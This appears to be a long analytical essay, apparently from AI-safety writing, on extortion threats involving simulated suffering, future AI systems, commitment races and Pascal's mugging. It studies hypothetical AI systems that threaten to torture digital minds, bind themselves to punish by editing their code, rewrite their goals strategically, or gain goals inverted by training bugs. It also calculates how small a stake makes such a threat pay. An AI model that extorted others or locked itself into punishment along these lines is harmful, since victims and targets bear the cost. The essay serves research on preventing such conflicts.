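The easiest way to create 3.8 × 10^17 victims is to copy one. If all the copies have exactly the same experience, a target might say that they share a single experience occurring on many computers. The year's total would then be one mind-year instead of 3.8 × 10^17, and the threat would be trivial compared with all the suffering in history.

Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) against the view that duplicate experiences add nothing to the total. If the universe is large enough, every possible human experience probably already occurs somewhere, if only by chance. Torturing a person would then do no harm on this view, since an identical experience exists elsewhere anyway. Almost everyone finds that conclusion absurd, and the simplest way to avoid it is to count each copy.

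Counting each identical copy as a separate sufferer also has odd consequences. Some computers perform every calculation twice and compare the results to catch errors. If both runs count, this routine precaution doubles the suffering, and a threatener could claim twice as many victims just by switching it on. It is unclear whether two processors that work in lockstep and constantly check each other are running two minds or one.

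Very small differences between the copies avoid most of the problem. Fifty-nine binary digits are enough to give each of the 3.8 × 10^17 victims a unique number, which the victim could see on the wall of a simulated cell. A little random noise in each simulation would also make the minds' thoughts diverge. The 1-kilowatt figure already allows for computing each mind separately.

A target might still object that a different number on the wall is too small a difference to matter, and count two victims as fully separate only if their experiences differ a great deal. That rule would also shrink the historical baseline, since the lives of 10^19 mites probably contain many nearly identical moments.

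The rule gives its strangest results for extreme suffering. If such pain takes up a mind's whole attention, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest it may, victims with different memories could have nearly the same experience at its peak. The target would then have to discount their pain most when it is worst. The same would apply to two people trapped in a fire, but hardly anyone thinks the second person's pain counts for less because it feels just like the first's.

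## Why concern for total welfare gives a threatener leverage, and over how much

As readers of Armstrong's boxed-AI case noticed, agent A gains leverage over agent B if B cares about aggregate welfare, because B would then give something up to protect victims that A can create on its own hardware. If B lacks that concern, A may have no leverage, even with enough hardware to cause more suffering than has occurred in all of history.

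Forethought describes the same mechanism with animals. Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob complies, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Customers don't usually think that about a shop, but Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that extortion is hard to distinguish from trade. A barista who won't hand over a $3.95 latte until the customer pays is also withholding something to get money.

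### What different targets leave exposed

How much A can threaten depends on what B cares about:

| What the target cares about | What the threatener must do | Effect of threatening a thousand times as many victims |
|---|---|---|
| Its own survival | Reach the target and overpower it | None |
| Its own citizens | Reach them, or get the data to copy them | More leverage until it has threatened every citizen |
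| Everyone's welfare, up to a limit | Run minds anywhere | More leverage until it reaches the limit |
| Everyone's welfare, without limit | Run minds anywhere | A thousand times the leverage |

If B cares about every stranger in the universe but feels that a billion victims are hardly worse than a million, A gains little by threatening the larger number. But if B's concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, A can always get more leverage by adding hardware to run more victims.

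Decision theorists describe such concerns with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent thinks it is. The function is unbounded if the numbers have no limit. In *Change utility, reduce extortion*, Armstrong warns that a friendly AI with an unbounded utility function would give an extorting AI "a lot of leverage", because the extorter could threaten it with unlimited losses. Designers might cap an AI's concern for this reason.

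A target can be easier to extort if it thinks there is a limit to how good things can be but no real limit to how bad, a kind of view Forethought mentions. Suppose B thinks that a thousand thriving galaxies are about as good as the future can get, and owns ten thousand. Losing a tenth of them would barely matter to B, so even a small threat could persuade it to give them up. A would not need to threaten anything enormous, so an executed threat might do less harm than one aimed at an agent that wants every galaxy it can get.

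A could also threaten to destroy things that B values, or not to create them. Forethought finds these threats less worrying, because threatening a specific harm generally gives A more leverage for the same resources.

### How large the threat has to be

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, reduces a threat to two choices. The target can comply or resist, and the threatener can then accept the outcome or punish. Punishing usually costs the threatener something, so the target has reason to doubt that it will happen. It has to weigh a certain cost against an uncertain harm, and it does better to comply when

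p × H > C

C is what the target loses by complying and H is the threatened harm, both by the target's standards. p is how much refusal raises the chance of that harm. If A would torture its victims with 90% probability after a refusal and 40% after a payment, p is 0.5. If A is a sadist who would torture them either way, p is zero and B has no reason to pay.

Tobias Baumann, a researcher on s-risks, gives a simple case in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, a loss twenty times her own. She demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob cares only about his expected wealth, he should pay when he thinks refusing raises the chance that she presses the button by more than 10%.

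For a threat against aggregate welfare, the corresponding number is the *harm ratio*, which is the badness of the suffering that one unit of resources can produce divided by the good that the same unit can produce, both judged by the target's standards. Suppose A can create a year of agony with the same energy as a year of the happiest life. If B thinks the year of agony is 100 times as bad as the happy year is good, the ratio is 100. Estimates of the true ratio differ widely, and the values used here are only examples.

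Suppose A wants 10% of B's resources, which B would otherwise use to create good lives. Counting everything B owns as 1, the cost of complying is 0.1. If A stakes an amount *s* on the threat and the harm ratio is *k*, the threatened harm is *k* × *s*. With p at 0.5, B complies when

0.5 × k × s > 0.1, so s > 0.2 ÷ k

A must stake resources equal to 20% of B's if the harm ratio is 1, but only 0.2% if the ratio is 100. At the higher ratio, an agent with just 0.2% of B's resources could stake enough, though it would have to stake everything it had.

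B considers the harm equally bad in both cases. It has to exceed C ÷ p, which is 20% of all the good that B's resources could do. A higher harm ratio lets A threaten that much harm with less hardware and fewer victims. The harm would be smaller only if A demanded less, B valued its resources less, or B thought A was more likely to follow through.

A's original threat, a billion minds in agony for a thousand years, would therefore be far too small to win territory in space. Carrying it out would use one terawatt of A's power. With a harm ratio of 100 and p at 0.5, B would give up at most 50 terawatts over the same period to prevent it. That is two and a half times as much power as humanity now uses, but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

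If B owned a single star like the Sun and A wanted a tenth of its power, A would have to stake about 7.6 × 10^23 watts even with a harm ratio of 100. At 1 kilowatt per mind, that power would run 7.6 × 10^20 victims for as long as B would otherwise have kept the power A wanted. In one year, they would experience about 250 million times as many mind-years as all the people in history. A doesn't need to be cruel to choose a threat this large, because B would be better off refusing any smaller one.

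### When a threat pays although most targets refuse

A also has to consider what the threat costs it. Assume that it uses up the staked resources only if B refuses, that it then always carries out the threat, and that it values a unit of B's resources as much as a unit of its own. If *q* is the chance that B complies, A expects to gain 0.1 × q and lose s × (1 − q). The threat pays when

q > s ÷ (s + 0.1)

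If A stakes the minimum, this simplifies to q > 1 ÷ (1 + p × k), which does not depend on the size of the demand.

| Harm ratio | Minimum stake, as a share of B's resources | Chance of compliance needed to break even | Refusals per success at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2% | 17% | 5 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 500 |

With a harm ratio of 1, A must succeed two times out of three to break even, so it would probably threaten only targets it expected to give in. With a ratio of 100, it could make the same threat to 51 similar targets, carry it out against 50 and still break even because one gave in. Each executed threat would be as bad, by the target's standards, as losing a fifth of everything the target could achieve.

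Threats that take few resources to carry out are therefore dangerous even if most targets refuse. A high refusal rate would stop a threatener who had to risk a lot on each attempt, but one who risks little and can still cause great harm might keep trying.

It also gives A a reason to threaten more than the minimum, because A doesn't know exactly how B judges the harm or how likely B thinks A is to follow through. Suppose the harm ratio is 100 and B has an even chance of complying. Doubling the stake from 0.2% to 0.4% of B's resources is worthwhile for A if it raises the chance of compliance by about one percentage point. If B still refuses, the harm is twice as great. Baumann similarly notes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that a threatener might want to make its threat as big as possible to force the target to give in.

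### Where the model breaks down

The break-even figures depend on how often A follows through and how much it values distant territory. If A carries out only half of its failed threats, it needs only a 50% chance of compliance with a harm ratio of 1, and about 1% with a ratio of 100. If distant territory is worth only half as much to A as its own, and A carries out every failed threat, the figures rise to 80% and about 4%. Both changes matter much more when inflicting harm takes a lot of resources.

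The formula also assumes that A always punishes a refusal, but doesn't explain why A would use resources on punishment once the threat has failed. B's estimate of p depends on A's reason for doing so, and if B thinks p is close to zero, only an enormous threat can sway B. B may also think A is less likely to carry out a very large threat because it would take more resources. If doubling H halved p, p × H would stay the same and A would gain no leverage from the larger threat.

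Baumann's example, like this calculation, involves two players who meet once. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that signals to other agents can matter in practice. If B expects that paying once will bring nine more demands of the same size, it expects complying to take everything it owns, so A must stake ten times as much. A target that expects endless demands may do better to refuse them all. But A may want a reputation for carrying out its threats, which would make its next target more likely to pay.

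The 10% demand is an assumption too. Baumann observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since both sides would be better off agreeing on a payment than having A carry out the threat. With a stake of 0.2% and a harm ratio of 100, B would pay anything up to 10%, and A might settle for much less. The harm occurs if they fail to agree, which can happen even when both would have accepted the same payment below 10%.

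The model also leaves out war, counter-threats and punishment of A by other powers. A target that followed the formula exactly would be certain either to comply or to refuse, so *q* describes A's uncertainty about B. If A knew B's values and beliefs perfectly, it would make only threats that B would comply with, and any refusals would have other causes.

### Pascal's mugging

If a target complies whenever p × H is greater than C, and there is no limit to H, then any p above zero is enough if H is large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007. In his example, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars.

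That number comes from a notation in which each extra arrow produces vastly larger numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The mugger's number has one more arrow and is far larger still. Hardly anyone would believe him, but Yudkowsky argues that even if the probability that he is telling the truth had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, the expected number of deaths would still be enormous.

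Yudkowsky worried about how an AI would respond to the mugger. *Solomonoff induction*, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely, assigns a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to describe it, but ignores the program's running time and memory use. A short program can describe an immense number of victims, so the threatened harm can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the threat, but an AI that strictly weighed harm by its probability might neglect everything on Earth because of it.

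In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the mugger offers a reward instead. Pascal admits that his utility function is unbounded and that he counts two happy days as twice as good as one. His wallet contains ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for it, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion. The expected return is a hundred happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

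If B can see that A controls a star and has good reason to think that A follows through on threats, then A's threat is a serious danger rather than a Pascal's mugging. With p at 0.5, B is in much the same position as a bank clerk facing an armed robber. But an agent confined to one planet could claim to own a galaxy, or to be about to conquer one, and ask B to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants only paperclips, and a threatener who claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to remove all the paperclips from it. A probability of 10^-12 would be enough to make the AI give in.

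*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a mugging whose stakes don't depend on magic, using plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every way of avoiding the problem has a drawback. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

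Anyone who accepts the whole series is called *reckless*, meaning willing to give up any certain good for a chance, however tiny, of something vast enough. Someone who stops along the way is *timid*, meaning that at some point no increase in the reward makes up for a slight drop in its probability. The remaining option is to deny that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X must be better than Z. The same choice arises for suffering. A reckless target would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of enough additional years of it.

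#### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

With a limit on utility, a mugger can no longer make up for a low probability by threatening a larger harm. If B thinks nothing could be worse than losing L, its expected loss from refusing a threat is at most p × L, where p is the probability that A carries out the threat. If L is 5% of the value of B's resources, B will always refuse a demand for 10%, even if A is certain to carry out the threat.

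A proof in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) supports such limits. It applies to agents that use probabilities like those in Solomonoff induction and whose utility functions a computer could calculate. Their expected utilities add up to a definite number only if the utility functions are bounded. Otherwise, there are always further hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum never converges. An unbounded agent of this kind can't calculate the value of any action, even when no one is threatening it.

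*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many decision theorists have concluded that unbounded utility is irrational. But if utility is bounded, the value of an extra happy life must depend on how many there already are. The paper also presents an alternative that keeps unbounded utilities and compares infinite expected values. This lets an agent rank gambles with infinite payoffs, but it doesn't stop a mugger, because even a tiny chance of an infinite payoff still has an infinite expected value.

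Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit because they share the common view that additional bad lives don't become less bad as they accumulate. With a limit, B would also have to find out how much misery distant galaxies already contained before deciding how bad A's threat was, even though B can't influence that misery. This seems wrong to anyone who thinks a person's agony is just as bad whatever happened elsewhere, as a target that cares about total welfare presumably does.

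#### Trusting larger claims less

Another reply is to treat a claim as less believable the more victims it involves, because anyone can name a large number and a liar has good reason to. One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that even someone who really could destroy huge unseen populations, with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars, would do better to exaggerate and ask for more.

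According to an archived version of Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, people had suggested giving a low initial probability to any situation where very many people are hurt. The economist Robin Hanson proposed assuming instead that such situations have little to do with what a random person claims he can cause. If the probability of a claim falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, naming a larger number never raises the expected harm. A claim about 10^20 victims would then be at least ten billion times less probable than one about 10^10.

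Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but called this a hack. The penalty might imply that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since that would take less computation than real galaxies.

A penalty on claims is easier to defend than a penalty on large universes, but it protects B only from unsupported claims. B can check A's hardware by measuring its waste heat. B's remaining doubts, about the program and A's intentions, need not increase with every additional victim.

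The probability p can also be zero or negative when the threatener is a complete stranger. Another reader asked why refusing the mugger should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Typing the letters QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause immense suffering somewhere, but it could just as conceivably prevent some, so nobody avoids typing them. The mugger's words presumably make the possibilities a little less balanced, and with a number as large as his, even a slight imbalance matters. This objection therefore works only if the possibilities cancel out almost perfectly.

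#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A target could also treat very small probabilities as zero. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* is an attempt to find a principled threshold, though by its own account some arbitrariness remains. If B ignores probabilities below one in a million, a threat that B considers half that likely gives the threatener no leverage, but one that B considers twice that likely can give the threatener as much as it wants.

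The simplest version of the rule also fails because its result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. A threat to torture about 10^20 minds covers a huge number of slightly different outcomes, each with a tiny probability, so a target that ignored them all would ignore a threat that was almost certain. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by discounting only the very best and very worst outcomes, and using those just to break ties. This protects B from the mugger, but it makes no difference to a threat with a probability of 0.5.

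In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) reaches a similar result without choosing a cut-off. He requires an agent to prefer one option to another only if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Agents who care about the total value in the world are already very uncertain how large that total is. With enough of this uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value meet this condition. Gambles whose expected value is higher only because of sufficiently tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes don't, so the agent may refuse the mugger.

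All three replies can help against a bluffing stranger, but only a limit on utility also helps against a threatener with real hardware and a record of carrying out its threats.

### Would an ordinary threat work better?

Most people would care little about a threat to torture simulated strangers. If someone told an American president that 10^50 digital minds would suffer unless he changed a policy, he would probably ignore the threat. He would take a threat to a single identifiable American more seriously. Even a philosopher who cares about digital minds has a family, a career and a body, and anyone ruthless enough to torture a billion simulations could threaten those instead.

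Threats that exploit general compassion are rare today, although anyone could threaten to mistreat animals unless vegans paid. In 2005 the owners of a pet rabbit called Toby announced on a website that they would eat him unless the public gave them $50,000, though this may have been a joke. Such threats are probably rare because people who care about animals are scattered, control few resources and have no one who could decide to pay on their behalf. People who come to care about digital minds may be just as scattered.

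This is a good reason not to expect many such threats against people today. It applies less to a future AI system that controls many stars and was built to promote total welfare. Such a system has no family to threaten, can keep copies of itself in many places, and can make one decision about all of its resources. If its concern grows in proportion to the number of victims, it won't be insensitive to large numbers the way people are. Baumann expects that when an AI system controls important economic resources, other AI systems may have an incentive to extort it by threatening what it values.

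The formula for the size of a threat also shows when a conventional threat would be better, which is when it does more harm, by the target's standards, for the same resources. In Baumann's example, Alice spends $500 to destroy $10,000, a ratio of 20. If A could destroy B's property at that ratio, it should threaten simulated victims only if the harm ratio was above 20. If A must spend one unit of its own resources to destroy one unit of B's, any harm ratio above 1 favours simulated victims. Attacking defended stars many light-years away may take a lot of resources, which makes the conventional threat less attractive.

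Conventional threats are also limited because A can't destroy more than B owns. If A demands 10% of B's resources and p is below 0.1, even threatening to destroy everything B has won't make B comply. A could still succeed by threatening to create suffering that B considers worse than losing everything. Threatening to harm simulated victims is therefore more useful to an agent whose threats others doubt than to one known for carrying them out.

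Altruists might not remain poor and scattered either. Forethought imagines a bargain in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, receive every other accessible galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Even if the total utilitarians were a small minority, they would own almost all the territory and care about every being in it. Forethought adds that people with the right moral values may be less likely to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

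An AI might acquire this kind of concern for strategic reasons. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that was built to make paperclips and wants people to trust it. It changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips, its programmers' wishes and the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that others can verify the change. It then realises that somebody could blackmail it by threatening to kill many people, so it changes itself again to hate giving in and makes sure potential blackmailers know this.

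Threateners would have to learn what an AI cares about, which the AI might try to hide. Miller and colleagues think this would be hard for an AI spread across many light-years, because it would have to store its code in many places and coordinate all its parts. Its actions would also reveal its values over time.

Nobody knows whether powerful AI systems will have such simple goals. An AI might care about total welfare only a little, alongside many other things that A can't threaten from a distance. If the target gave total welfare a hundredth of the weight in the earlier example but still valued its territory as much for other reasons, A would need to stake a hundred times as much. With a harm ratio of 100, the minimum stake would rise from 0.2% of the target's resources to 20%, and A would again need about two targets in three to give in.

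## Why a threat would ever be carried out

Suppose agent A threatens to keep a billion minds in agony unless agent B gives up a tenth of its territory, and B refuses. A can now use a terawatt of power to carry out the threat, or use that power for something it wants. The torture would no longer gain A any territory. It would leave A slightly worse off and B much worse off, when both would have preferred a settlement.

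Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two sides dividing $100. Fighting costs each side $20 and gives it an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each. Both sides would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon shows that such splits always exist if there is one true probability of victory, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide what they are fighting over. He doubts that many disputes fail the last condition, because the sides can add payments or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts to avoid wars. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of commitment.

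An executed threat is even harder to explain than a war, because the winner of a war at least gets what was fought over. In his research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Jesse Clifton points out that a threatener who follows through spends resources causing the harm and may face retaliation or legal action. A full explanation has to cover both why the target refuses and why the threatener goes ahead anyway.

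### Commitments made before the reply

If A waits for B's answer before deciding whether to punish, it will do nothing if B refuses. B can foresee this, so it refuses. A can avoid this with a *commitment*, a step that binds it in advance. For example, A could give control of its computers to a machine that nobody, including A, can stop, and that will run the victims unless B transfers the territory by a certain date.

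Take the earlier example, in which A demands 10% of B's resources and stakes an amount equal to 0.2% of them. Suppose that building the machine raises the chance that B pays from zero to one half. A then gains 10% of B's resources half the time and loses its stake the other half, for an expected gain of 4.9%. The commitment is worthwhile for A even though it may lead to torture that benefits nobody. A takes that risk before B responds, and can no longer call off the threat once B refuses.

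People find it hard to bind themselves to carrying out a threat. In *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019), a toddler threatens to hold her breath until her parents give her candy, but she can't make herself do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by editing its own code, and Kokotajlo expects this to make devastating commitments much easier for AI systems than for people.

A desire for revenge can commit an agent to its threats, as the machine does. An agent that wants to hurt anyone who defies it will follow through without any outside mechanism, and others who know this will take its threats seriously. DiGiovanni suggests that training could select for such a preference in AI systems, much as evolution seems to have done in people, or that systems could pick it up by imitating human writing. The commitment would then exist without anyone having decided to make it.

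Fearon uses "commitment problem" to mean the inability to commit to keeping a bargain. B might give up a tenth of its territory if it could be sure that A would never demand more. If A can't guarantee that, B may refuse an offer that would otherwise suit both of them. An agent that can bind itself to punish but can't bind itself to stop making demands is therefore especially dangerous. That combination is quite likely, because a machine that runs one program on one date is much simpler than a guarantee covering everything A and its successors will ever do.

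### What each side doesn't know about the other

Even with a binding commitment, A doesn't want to make a demand that B will refuse, but it may do so because it doesn't know how much B cares about the victims. Suppose half of A's possible targets would give up to 10% of their resources to save the victims, the other half would give only up to 4%, and A can't tell them apart. If A demands 4%, all of them agree and A gains 4%. If A demands 10%, only half agree, but A expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 4.9%, where 0.2 is what A loses by carrying out a threat. A therefore demands 10% and carries out the threat against the half that refuse. In each of those cases, a transfer of 3% would have left both sides better off.

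Fearon proves a general result of this kind for war. If one country doesn't know how costly its rival would find a war, and its own costs are not too high, its best demand usually carries some risk of war. The rival can't remove the risk just by announcing what it would fight for. Similarly, a target that cares a great deal about the victims would also claim to care only a little, to try to get a smaller demand, so the threatener learns nothing from the claim.

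B may be equally uncertain about A. Suppose only one threatener in five has built a machine that it can't stop, and the rest are bluffing. If the threatened harm is as bad for B as losing 20% of its resources, the expected harm from refusing is equivalent to losing 4%, which is less than the 10% demanded. B is therefore right to refuse, even though the victims will suffer one time in five.

Threateners who aren't bluffing would like to prove it, but bluffers would copy any signal that was easy to send. Fearon lists actions that governments use to show resolve, such as building weapons, mobilising troops and making public statements that would embarrass them if they backed down. A signal works only if a less determined government would be unwilling to send it, and actions that create a real danger of war meet this requirement very well. A threatener with digital minds might similarly torture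 a million of them to show that it is ready to torture a billion. Those million would then suffer even if B eventually gave in.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had reason to say this whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon's other example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and had used it to plan an offensive. Governments rarely publish such plans, because an enemy who knows them is harder to beat.

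Both cases involve governments that had dealt with each other for decades. AI systems might understand each other better than those governments did, or much worse. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same model to a conflict between people and an AI with broadly human abilities, and argues that information failures are especially likely there. The AI's capabilities would be hard to measure, people would struggle to interpret its internal workings, and the two sides would analyse the same information differently. Two AI systems with very different designs might face some of the same difficulties.

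### Reputation with later targets

A may also punish B to influence others. Suppose A plans to make the same demand of 20 more targets, each as rich as B. Carrying out the threat against B costs A 0.2% of one target's resources, and each later payment would be worth 10%. Punishing B is worthwhile if it raises each later target's chance of paying by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A needs no machine in this case, because it still has something to gain after B has refused.

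This works only if later targets learn what A did, despite the long delays between distant stars, and believe that A would treat them the same way. It also faces a problem in game theory that Reinhard Selten called the chain-store paradox. A has no reason to punish its last target, since there is nobody left to threaten. If the last target knows this, it will refuse regardless of what A did before, so A has no reason to punish the second-to-last target either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to B. Later work showed that the argument fails if nobody knows which target will be the last, or if the targets even slightly suspect that A enjoys punishing people. A might then punish early refusals to maintain that suspicion.

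Targets can build reputations too. Kokotajlo notes that even someone who cares only about consequences won't give a bully their lunch money if that invites more bullying. But he thinks concern for reputation may do less to stop AI systems from giving in than it does to stop people. A threat could be so devastating that the target gives in despite the damage to its reputation, and an AI may not believe that many other powerful agents are waiting to exploit its weakness. The danger increases if both sides care about their reputations, because the target wants to be known for refusing and the threatener wants to be known for punishing refusals. Each then has a reason to accept a terrible outcome this time in exchange for better treatment later.

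### Two commitments at once

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since the other driver must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Extortion has a similar structure. A can bind itself to punish, and B can bind itself to refuse. With the same numbers as before, and assuming that A makes no threat unless it has bound itself, the results are as follows, in percentages of B's resources:

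| | B has bound itself to refuse | B is free to comply |
|---|---|---|
| A has bound itself to punish | A loses 0.2, B loses 20 | A gains 10, B loses 10 |
| A has not bound itself | No change | No change |

If the target sees that the threatener has already committed to carrying out the threat, the target gives in. If the threatener sees that the target has already committed to refusing, the threatener has no reason to make the threat. The threatener carries out the threat, and the victims suffer, when each side commits before learning what the other has done.

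Unlike a driver in Chicken, A risks very little. Even if A thinks there is a 90% chance that B has already bound itself to refuse, A still expects to gain 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.82%, by committing blindly. A therefore commits, and nine times out of ten it carries out the threat.

Kokotajlo calls the rush to commit first a *commitment race*. He thinks it can trap any agent that judges its options purely by their consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat if its reputation doesn't matter enough. These agents would all do better if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each one gains by committing early, so they may commit before they know enough to do it well.

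A commitment is "early" here if the agent made it knowing little about the other side's commitments, even if it was not made first. If A can predict B in detail, B's future actions may influence A before the two have exchanged any messages. B then has a reason to settle on a tough policy without studying A first.

The commitments can also be defensive. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and regards any demand for more as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, each makes a request it considers reasonable, and they end up in an all-out war that both regard as self-defence.

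The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a simpler case. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done, so together they require 120%. Both may make the commitment unconditional rather than promise to withdraw if the demands turn out to be incompatible, because an AI that is known to back down invites others to demand more.

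Kokotajlo himself is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The revised claim is only that the proposed method would stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

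### Errors and malfunctions

A threat can also be carried out by mistake. A commitment that nobody can reverse is convincing, but it also prevents anyone from correcting an error. B might pay and the confirmation get lost, in which case a machine that nobody can stop would start the torture on schedule. If A made a million threats and every target paid, an error rate of one in a thousand would still mean a thousand executed threats.

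Nuclear weapons have come close to causing a disaster of this kind. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. A fully automatic retaliation system would have been a more credible threat than one that depended on Petrov, but it might have started a war that night.

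Errors can also affect an agent's goals. DiGiovanni describes a 2019 bug at OpenAI that trained a language model to produce the kind of output people rated worst, which the researchers had meant to train it to avoid. A similar error in a powerful AI designed to reduce suffering could give it the goal of increasing suffering. It might present its plans as threats, but it would carry them out whether or not anyone met its demands.

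### Would highly capable agents avoid all this?

There is a serious argument that highly capable agents would avoid carrying out threats. Executing a threat wastes resources and leaves both sides worse off than a settlement, which such agents should be good at finding. If the threatener, A, and its target, B, could read each other's code, B would know whether A had really committed to carrying out the threat, and A would know how much B cared about the victims, so neither would misjudge the other. Enforceable contracts would let A guarantee that it won't make further demands. If B also had a well-known policy of never giving in, A would have no reason to threaten it.

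Clifton's agenda gives an example of how this could work when two countries dispute a territory. If both trusted the same simulator of a war between them, they could run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, but nobody would have to fight. The agenda also notes that the ability to make binding contracts seems to have brought human societies large gains from trade.

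In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual case for this unconvincing because each part of it has a weakness.

Transparency prevents harm when it lets both sides see each other before either has committed, but it makes threats more attractive when only one side has committed. Clifton's agenda points out that a country under close observation will find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, which makes two simultaneous commitments less likely. But a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Similarly, if B can read A's code, A can show B a commitment to torture that B would otherwise have dismissed as a bluff.

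Full transparency is also hard to achieve, since B would need to know that A was running the code it had shown and had no second system elsewhere. Even with perfect inspection, an agent may not want to reveal everything. If A knew how much B cared about the victims, for example, it could use that to choose its demand. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that earlier work on agents that can read each other's programs had neglected private information, and they study agents that can disclose it conditionally. B might reveal how much it cares about the victims only if A has committed not to raise its demand in response.

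Contracts can prevent harm only if both sides sign before making incompatible commitments and somebody or something enforces the terms. Many contracts would also help threateners. According to Clifton's agenda, the law doesn't usually let a threatener arrange to go to prison if it fails to carry out its threat. A perfectly neutral system for enforcing promises would let anyone make such an arrangement.

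#### Policies of refusing and policies of punishing

The policy of refusal is probably the strongest part of the case. Some decision theorists think that an agent should choose the policy that works best overall, given how others will respond to it, and stick to it even when a single act looks harmful. Under *updateless* decision theories, which take this approach, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. If A can predict that B's policy is to refuse, threatening B is pointless, just as it would be pointless for the boxed AI to threaten a Dave who would always press the reset button.

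B can sometimes give in and still deter threats. Suppose B and another person are dividing $10, and B thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6, B can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than the $5 they would have got by asking for a fair share. But if A needs only about a 2% chance of payment to break even, as in the example with a harm ratio of 100, B has to refuse more than 98% of the time to deter the threat. The less A stands to lose from a threat, the closer B has to come to always refusing.

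Refusal deters only threateners who expect it and have not yet committed themselves. If A has already built its machine, or if A wrongly thinks B will give in, B's policy leads to the harm it was meant to prevent. B can still defend the policy because it may have deterred many other threats, but this doesn't help the victims of the threat that is carried out.

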